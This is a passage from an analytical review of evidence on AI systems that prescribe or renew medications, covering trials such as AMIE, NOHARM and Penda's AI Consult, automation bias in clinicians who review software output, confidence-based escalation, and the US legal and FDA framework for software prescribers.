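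The same researchers also created RxQA, a separate test of medication knowledge with 600 multiple-choice questions based on official US and UK drug information. A question might ask for the right starting dose of lisinopril in a patient with poor kidney function. Gemini drafted the questions, and eight pharmacists then revised them and rated their difficulty. Six primary care physicians, three in the US group and three in the UK group, answered questions for comparison.

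With the drug information available, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly and the physicians 47.8%. On the easier questions the scores were 73.8% and 67.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would give 25%.

These scores are low for a test in which everyone could consult the source of the answers. They are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini had failed to answer without the drug information, which made the test harder than everyday prescribing. Physicians also normally have a pharmacist to catch their mistakes. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5, and newer models would probably do better.

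Even a perfect score on multiple-choice questions would leave much of the work of renewing a prescription untested. A question about lisinopril and kidney function has to include the fact that the patient's kidneys are weak, while a renewal system may have to notice that nobody has tested them for two years.

### Withholding advice until a physician has reviewed it

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers tried a more cautious arrangement. Their system, g-AMIE (the "g" stands for guardrails), interviews patients but must not give them an individual diagnosis or recommend treatment. One program conducts the interview, another checks each reply and removes any such advice, and a third then writes a clinical note, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these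 alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician therefore reviews all individual advice, not just prescriptions, before the patient receives it.

Researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with patient actors. They compared it with two groups of clinicians who, like g-AMIE, were barred from giving advice: nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. More experienced physicians supervised g-AMIE and both groups, and independent physicians graded the results. g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, including the quality of its proposed treatment. Supervising it also took less of a physician's time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

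The comparison is artificial, because doctors rarely interview patients while avoiding any hint of what they think is wrong. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outscored the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to working this way. Vedadi and colleagues say their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study is therefore better evidence on whether the division of labour is workable than on whether software outperforms a doctor working normally.

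One of the notes reproduced in the paper also shows a weakness of having a physician supervise g-AMIE. The patient might have needed hospital care, but the note did not mention it, so the physician would have to notice the omission to correct it.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency appointments chatted with it up to five days before their visit. A supervising physician watched each chat live and could interrupt if it seemed dangerous. No chat had to be stopped, although a supervisor stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 3% of such chats were dangerous enough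 to stop, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the treating clinician saw. For the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, panels of three physicians graded AMIE's plan and the clinician's plan without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

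The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could see the patient's records, order tests and, at in-person visits, examine the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. The clinicians also received the chat transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, and had read it in 44 of the 60 cases for which they returned a survey. AMIE may therefore have improved some of the plans with which its own were compared. Nobody followed AMIE's plans, so the study can't show how patients would have fared on them.

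The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language or could not use a computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed much longer chats, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists and complicated histories. People who need regular prescription renewals are also often older, with many medications and complicated histories.

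Halfway through, the researchers also replaced the underlying model with a smaller one because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results come from a mixture of two systems. A prescribing service could easily make the same kind of change, and its earlier test results would then apply to a model it no longer uses.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied how a plan might hurt a patient, whereas the AMIE studies mostly assessed whether a plan was good. They selected 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case they listed about 40 things a doctor might plausibly do, such as order a test, start a drug or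 tell the patient when to seek emergency help.

Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 1 to 3, and an error of omission if it leaves out one rated 7 to 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

The current version of the study, from 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at nearly one in four. Phull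 (2026), the chief medical officer of Doximity, which sells a clinical tool, says in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that it also beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no scores.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which can mislead because a reader sees only what the plan includes. The scoring method gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs to stop a dangerous drug, which is worth 24 points, and would benefit from four minor pieces of advice worth 1 point each. A plan with all the minor advice but nothing about the drug would look sensible and free of mistakes, but it would cover only 4 of the 28 points, or 14%.

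Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing. That doctor made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the models, so 37 of the 100 cases had at least one step that was critical to take. Even if all of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical step in at most about a quarter of those cases (8.9 ÷ 37). For Llama 4 Maverick, the figure could be as high as two-thirds.

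These percentages are not rates of injury. A language model graded the answers, and although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, it was strict, often counting an omission when a plan implied a step without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question may not have expected in the answer. The questions came from doctors and concerned cases difficult enough to need a specialist. Patients asking about ordinary problems in their own words could get better or worse answers, so the results may not show how often chatbots give the public dangerous advice, although Klaus and MacCarthy treat them as a measure of this.

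The study's consistency test is more directly relevant to prescribing. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated item to the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants. Real patients constantly mention irrelevant things, so a renewal agent would face this problem in nearly every interview.

The researchers also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians, who each answered six, some with AI and some without. Physicians with AI scored higher than those without, but still lower than many of the models alone. They often left out good suggestions from the AI. The scoring rewards thorough written answers, which may put busy physicians at a disadvantage. The results are still evidence that software can remind doctors of things they would have missed, but they don't show whether doctors notice when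 the software is wrong.

An average can also hide bad failures on particular topics. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions from 0 to 4, with 4 being the worst. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios (harm reduction means making a risky behaviour less dangerous), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus scored 0 and Google's Gemini 0.2. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several other scenarios. A developer choosing a model for one group of drugs would learn more from tests on those drugs than from an overall ranking.

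Omissions matter most when software acts alone. A clinician who reads an incomplete plan may add the missing potassium test, whereas an autonomous system would issue the prescription without it.

### Orders in a simulated health record

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) can enter orders as well as plan treatment. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues published their study of it in *Nature* in June 2026, on the same day as an updated version of the AMIE disease-management study, according to Nature Asia (2026). The researchers built a simulated health record from past patients' files. According to Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, MIRA can use it to order tests, interpret the results, prescribe drugs, recommend procedures and decide whether to admit or discharge the patient.

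The safety checks found three instances in which MIRA prescribed drugs with duplicate effects, though reviewers judged each one clinically reasonable. Its most common prescription error was choosing the wrong route, which is how the patient takes the drug, such as by mouth or by injection.

Small error rates in each part of a prescription add up to a larger one for the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prescription has five fields (drug, dose, route, frequency and duration) and the software gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Then 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of its prescriptions would be entirely correct. A pharmacy computer would reject some of the rest, such as a tablet ordered as an injection. It would not catch a dose that is normal for most patients but wrong for the one being treated.

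MIRA is closer to a prescribing system than a chatbot that writes advice is, because the researchers could inspect the exact order it would have sent. But they checked only some of its output, and only for kinds of error they had chosen beforehand. The simulated record was also neatly structured, whereas in a real clinic the instruction to stop a drug may be in a scanned letter that no program has read.

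### Doctronic's 500 urgent-care encounters

The most widely quoted evidence for Doctronic's system comes from the company. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat et al., 2025) compared the software with board-certified clinicians in 500 consecutive remote urgent-care appointments. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle is one of the paper's authors, and the company benefits commercially from a good result.

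The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. A language model judged the matches without knowing which answer came from the software. Human experts also reviewed cases, and where the diagnoses differed, they preferred the software's in 36.1% of cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and considered the rest equivalent.

Using real, consecutive patients is a strength, since the company could not pick the easy ones. The preference for the software's diagnosis also suggests that some mismatches were the clinician's mistakes. But an agreement rate of 99.2% means the treatment plans conflicted in only four of 500 cases, even though the diagnoses differed in nearly a hundred. So either the same treatment suited many different diagnoses or the standard for a match was loose.

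In urgent care the first explanation is quite plausible. Patients with a cold, mild flu or a sore throat may all get the same advice to rest, drink fluids, take a painkiller and come back if they get worse. If 95% of patients needed that advice, a program that gave it to everyone would agree with clinicians 95% of the time without assessing anyone. The remaining 5% would include the patients who most needed a good assessment. It would be more informative to report the agreement rate separately for patients who needed a prescription, and then for each drug and dose.

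Renewing a long-term drug is a different task from treating urgent-care patients, who arrive with a new complaint they can describe and many of whom recover whatever the doctor does. The 61-year-old woman who wants more lisinopril has no complaint, and whether she should get it depends on test results she may not know. A clinician and a program could agree perfectly on sore throats without either checking a creatinine result. The study is reasonable evidence that Doctronic's software can hold a useful conversation about a minor illness, but it is very weak evidence about renewals. The agreement rates from Utah's pilot are more relevant because they at least concern renewals.

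### What a test case leaves out

Test cases have to be answerable. Wu and colleagues added clarifying information to their cases so that specialists could judge them, and the AMIE scenarios came with a correct diagnosis and a reference treatment. Palepu and colleagues note that their cases required little of the searching through old records that real care involves. A model that does well on such cases may not detect when information is missing.

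Actors can imitate patients who withhold or distort information, as some of the AMIE scripts required, but the scriptwriter decides in advance what the patient is hiding. Real patients are less predictable, and in the Boston study two of the 114 people who started a session wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. One problem involved pregnancy and the other mental health, both of which the researchers had tried to exclude. Patients asking for a renewal also have a reason to distort their answers, because they may lose the drug if they give the wrong one.

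Follow-up in a simulation is even less realistic. The AMIE scripts fixed the patient's symptoms and test results at the second and third visits before anyone had prescribed anything. If the software had ordered ten times the right dose at the first visit, the specialists could have marked the plan down, but the actor would have returned with the same symptoms and results. These tests can therefore measure whether a plan looks right to an expert, but not whether it would have helped the patient.

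Researchers can include as many rare dangers as they like in a simulation, which is a large advantage over real cases. If, to use invented numbers, one renewal request in 200 came from a patient whose hospital had just stopped the drug, a sample of 500 ordinary requests would contain two or three such patients, far too few to show how often the software misses them. Researchers could instead write 500 such cases, varying how clearly the patient mentions the hospital stay. If the software wrongly renewed the drug in ten of them, it would miss 2% of these patients, or make one wrong renewal for this reason in every 10,000 requests. Researchers would still need data from real clinics to get the one-in-200 figure.

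## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the software's errors

Having a clinician approve each treatment plan protects against the software's errors only if the clinician rejects the wrong plans and approves the right ones. Researchers have tested whether this happens by giving doctors faulty advice and by recording how clinicians respond to warnings that are mostly sound.

### Doctors given faulty advice

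*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, is the most direct test. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

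Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the faulty set. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have read the planted errors.

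The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following the software's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and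 45.5%.

Both experiments used far more errors than a clinic would tolerate. This may make the results too optimistic, because frequent mistakes make people more careful, while a doctor who has just approved 200 sound renewals has little reason to check the next one closely. But checking a renewal can be easier than making a diagnosis, and *Cognitive reshaping* notes that people defer to software more when its answer is harder to verify. A reviewer can spot a wrong lisinopril dose in seconds, but has to open the patient's file to see that nobody has tested her kidneys for two years. According to the same review, showing the software's reasons does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

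There is some evidence against automation bias in live care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that physicians were not copying the assessments wholesale, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the study doesn't show what physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

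Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) also tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating that combined the output of three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Warning reviewers about particular cases therefore seems to help, though the true benefit could be small.

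### Warnings that clinicians ignore

Clinicians sometimes reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. Prescribing software has warned about allergies, interactions and high doses for decades, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged about half of the overrides they examined in American outpatient care to be appropriate. But clinicians who dismiss pointless warnings all day risk alert fatigue, in which they begin to dismiss important warnings too.

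Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, designed its AI Consult tool with this problem in mind. A language model, GPT-4o, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Only a red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

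*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had allocated the tool to clinicians at random within each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians graded a sample of the notes without knowing who had used it. They found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool (confidence interval 7% to 18%), or about one fewer for every 14 visits. Those two figures imply error rates of roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The graders often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either rate. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

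The software alone made little difference in the first month. Clinicians who saw its red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose warnings it recorded but did not display, and any effect on treatment errors was small enough to be due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against one another. After that, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool, compared with 40% in the other group. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

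Better notes did not clearly change how patients felt. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' own reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

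A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed patients more completely. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, who saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again rated treatment plans more highly in the AI group, so the tool probably improved clinicians' recorded decisions but benefited patients at most modestly over two weeks.

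Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red warnings. The experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part, and ignored the rest. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Following every warning would also have been unsafe, because about 4% contained unsafe or inappropriate advice.

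At Penda, the clinical officer makes a decision first and the software then checks it for gaps, the reverse of having a clinician approve an AI prescription. The clinician has therefore thought about the patient before seeing any advice. The Penda studies are good evidence for using software as a second check, but they do not show that clinicians would catch mistakes in orders written by software.

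### When review reduces errors

A reviewer who both misses errors and rejects correct orders may leave the total number of mistakes almost unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the 960 correct decisions, the review removes 20 errors and adds about 19, so about 39 decisions end up wrong.

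In general, with *N* cases and *E* software errors:

errors after review = *E* × (1 − share caught) + (*N* − *E*) × share of correct decisions overturned

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results for 1,000 cases:

| Software errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2% | 39 |
| 40 | 80% | 2% | 27 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.5% | 25 |
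| 100 | 50% | 2% | 68 |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 25 |

When the software makes 100 errors, clinician review cuts the total by about a third, but when it makes only 10, review more than doubles the total. As software improves, reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overturning its decisions, even though its errors become rarer and it gets harder to stay alert for them.

Counting all errors equally can make review look worse than it is. If a reviewer wrongly blocks the 61-year-old woman's lisinopril, she may need only a phone call to get it back, whereas a wrong drug could put her in hospital. If each missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongly blocked order, the first reviewer in the table reduces total harm by about 40%, from 200 units to 119. But a blocked renewal may mean weeks without treatment for a patient who can't reach a doctor, which makes the two mistakes closer in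 seriousness.

The experiments suggest that a 50% catch rate is not too pessimistic, but they don't establish that figure directly because they tested diagnosis and scan reading. A clinic could measure its own reviewers' catch rate by adding invented faulty orders to their queue and removing them before they reached a pharmacy. It would also need to add correct but unusual orders, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

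### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse after years of letting software do the first assessment. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

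The two groups of patients differed, and Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. However, the later group included more men, who had higher odds of an adenoma. This should have raised the detection rate slightly, which makes the result more striking.

Workload is a more serious problem. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and that tired or hurried doctors may miss more. He also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The detection rate with the software, which The Hospitalist gives as 25.3%, strengthens his objection because it was still below the rate before the software arrived.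 If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill and the software worked well, the assisted examinations should have done at least as well as the old ones, so something else had probably changed at the centres.

Other critics question whether such a decline would be bad. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to tasks the software can't do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this shift unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the software fails or misleads them, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

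Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without software, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly.

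Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may come to rely on software while they have it and regain their skills once they stop using it. An editorial on a separate three-year study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway. The evidence for permanent loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary loss would still matter for prescribing, because reviewers have to catch errors while the software is in use. Reviewers who also see their own patients would at least keep practising, unlike those who only approve orders.

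### Escalation by confidence

A system can escalate only the cases in which its confidence falls below a threshold, instead of asking a clinician to approve every case. If it escalates 50 cases in every 1,000, a clinician with the same total time can spend twenty times as long on each. LaRocco and colleagues argue that an autonomous prescriber needs such a mechanism because no clinician takes part in the initial decision.

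When the software is overconfident, more of its errors pass the confidence threshold. In a hypothetical example, if it reports 98% confidence in prescriptions that are right only 93% of the time, 70 of every 1,000 issued at that confidence would be wrong instead of 20.

Developers can correct consistent overconfidence. They group past cases by stated confidence, check how often the system was right in each group, and adjust the numbers so that a stated 98% becomes 93%. But they need reliable answers for all those cases, and the correction may stop working when the model or the patients change.

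A system's stated confidence can be accurate on average but too high for a small group of patients. Suppose a system prescribes for 1,000 patients with a stated confidence of 98%. It is right for 99% of the 950 patients with healthy kidneys, but for only 79% of the 50 with kidney disease. It makes about 20 errors in total, so its stated confidence is correct on average, but about one in five patients with kidney disease gets a wrong prescription. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for the groups most at risk.

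For a confidence threshold to escalate the right cases, the system has to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right in 96% of cases and reports 96% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will escalate either all of its cases or none.

Penda's traffic light rated the seriousness of a concern rather than the software's confidence, but its results show how imperfect this kind of sorting can be. Korom and colleagues' graders found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red, 54% on yellow and 34% on green, so a clinic that reviewed only red and yellow visits would have missed the errors in about a third of green ones. The colours did not help identify errors in the choice of diagnostic tests, which occurred in 29% of red visits, 33% of yellow and 31% of green.

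LaRocco and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for low confidence. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, arises when a case is ambiguous even to experts. If the woman's lisinopril controls her blood pressure well but gives her a mild cough, one good doctor might continue it and another might switch drugs, and training the software on more patients would not settle the question. The second, epistemic uncertainty, arises when a case is unlike those the software has learned from, such as that of a patient on a rare combination of transplant drugs. Training on more examples could reduce this kind of uncertainty.

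LaRocco and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the competing options when a case is ambiguous. If the case is unfamiliar, they would withhold any recommendation, because the system has no tested basis for one and the clinician might accept it anyway. The clinicians they surveyed tended to agree.

An overconfident model may fail to recognise an unfamiliar case. If the transplant patient's request resembles thousands of ordinary renewals, the model may assign it 98% confidence and issue the prescription. A fixed rule that escalates every transplant patient does not depend on the model's confidence, but its designers have to think of the danger beforehand. Confidence thresholds are therefore more useful alongside such rules and a narrow formulary than in place of them. LaRocco and colleagues accept that a system with all their safeguards would look more like closely supervised decision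 support than an autonomous prescriber.

### Review before issue, after issue or by sample

How much harm a clinician can prevent also depends on when the review takes place. Take the same invented 1,000 prescriptions, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers who catch half of the errors they see:

| Arrangement | Errors caught | What the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Every case before issue | 20 | The patient's first wrong dose |
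| Every case after issue | 20 | Later doses, and repeats in other patients |
| A 5% sample after issue | 1 | Mainly repeats in other patients |

The delay matters more for some drugs than others. A week of a cholesterol drug that a patient no longer needs will rarely do harm, but a week of flecainide could be fatal for someone who has recently had a heart attack. Reviewing prescriptions before they are issued also makes patients with correct prescriptions wait. A state that moves from approving every case to checking a monthly sample, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows, loses most of its ability to correct individual errors.

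Checking a sample of prescriptions is mainly a way to measure the system's performance. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that clinical AI can deteriorate gradually as patients, data and working practices change, and that incident reporting systems are poorly suited to detecting this. Sampling can find errors that nobody has complained about, but a change in the error rate takes longer to detect with small samples. Suppose a clinic checks 100 prescriptions a month, its reviewers catch half the errors, and the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. The reviewers would then find about four errors a month instead of two. But they would have found four or more in about one month out of seven even at the old rate, so one such month would be weak evidence that the system had got worse.

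Reviewers could make a sample more informative by reading each patient's file and deciding what to prescribe before seeing the software's answer. This would keep the software's answer from influencing their own. It would take much longer than approving a finished order, so it would be impractical for every renewal but feasible for a hundred a month.

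## Which laws let software prescribe

When a clinician approves an order before it reaches the pharmacy, American law treats the prescription as the clinician's own, no matter how much of it software prepared. Software that prescribes without a clinician's approval must satisfy both state and federal rules. States license the people who may prescribe, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold, and some software counts as a device.

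### What a valid prescription needs

Federal law lets pharmacies dispense certain drugs, including lisinopril, only on a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, as LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB238* (2025) explains. The prescriber must also authorise any refill, so the same rule covers renewals.

States license doctors and dentists to prescribe and, with varying limits, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others. A prescriber must usually have assessed the patient and must stay within the scope of the licence. Prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs also requires a federal registration. Software holds no licence, and a state board cannot suspend it or call it to a hearing, even though it might assess a patient as well as a hurried doctor does.

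Clinicians can get around some of these restrictions by giving instructions in advance. A doctor may sign a standing order that lets nurses vaccinate every adult who walks in. Similarly, a clinician prescribes insulin and software picks the doses within limits. Renewals are harder to fit into this pattern because the old authorisation has run out and only a practitioner can legally grant a new one. It is debatable whether a doctor has prescribed anything if their name goes on a renewal they see only afterwards or never. Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its own rules, but a state cannot waive a federal statute.

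### H.R. 238

A bill in Congress would expand the federal definition of "practitioner" to include AI if state law authorises it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the AI. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), in January 2025.

PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the FDA routes that would count towards letting software prescribe. They range from clearance, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, to full approval, which the agency requires for most high-risk devices. Emergency authorisation would also count, which is surprising because in an emergency the FDA can accept weaker evidence that a product works.

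According to its official title, the bill would "clarify" that AI can qualify, which suggests that the existing wording might already allow it. If so, a state could license prescribing software today, and the bill would add a requirement for FDA authorisation. If the existing wording covers only people, the bill would remove a ban. Either way, a state would still have to authorise the software by statute before it could prescribe, and an agreement not to enforce the rules, like Utah's, may not be enough.

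ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports the main objections. Fihn, the *JAMA Network Open* editor who compared prescribing software with self-driving cars, called the proposal premature because it does not specify drugs or settings, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. Schweikert could answer that the states and the FDA would set those limits, since a state would authorise particular drugs and the FDA authorises a device for a stated use. That would depend on both being strict. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, said in the same story that the technology was not nearly ready. He said this in February 2025, before most of the language-model tests described above, so his judgement now carries less weight than Fihn's point about the drafting.

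Schweikert's similar 2023 bill never left committee. H.R. 238 was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late July 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### When software counts as a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors. It must work from medical information, make its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for each one instead of relying mainly on the software.

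The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, under this guidance the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation.

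Software that acts alone or advises patients directly cannot use the exclusion, because no professional receives its recommendation. A program like the one in the LIGHT trial, which suggests blood pressure drugs to a doctor, is much closer to what Congress intended. daGOAT, the transplant system, would be a difficult case even if a physician could veto its decisions, because its forecasts are so hard to check.

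The exclusion depends on what the professional is able to check, even if they check less. A prescription renewal queue that displays the software's sources might qualify even if doctors approve each request in five seconds. The experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors would miss many errors in such a queue, so meeting the legal test is weak evidence of safety.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exclusion is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. It seems hard for a company to argue that renewing a prescription is clerical work if its agent asks about side effects and decides whether the drug is still suitable. But the FDA has not settled which functions of generative AI count as devices, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*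 (2026).

There is already a precedent for titration. In late June 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a product that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their clinician. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes it as the first FDA-cleared product with a patient-facing language model. The product resembles the Stanford voice assistant, and it avoids the licensing problem because a clinician has already prescribed the drug and set the dose range.

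### Testing software like a doctor

A device maker normally shows the FDA that its product performs as specified. Generative AI fits this process badly because people can ask it almost anything and its answers vary. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments on how to handle such products.

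The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence. At the lowest level, software only gives information, such as a heart disease risk score. At the second, it directs someone to act. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts with full autonomy. An agent that renews prescriptions while doctors check a monthly sample of its work could belong to either of the top two levels, depending on what counts as supervision.

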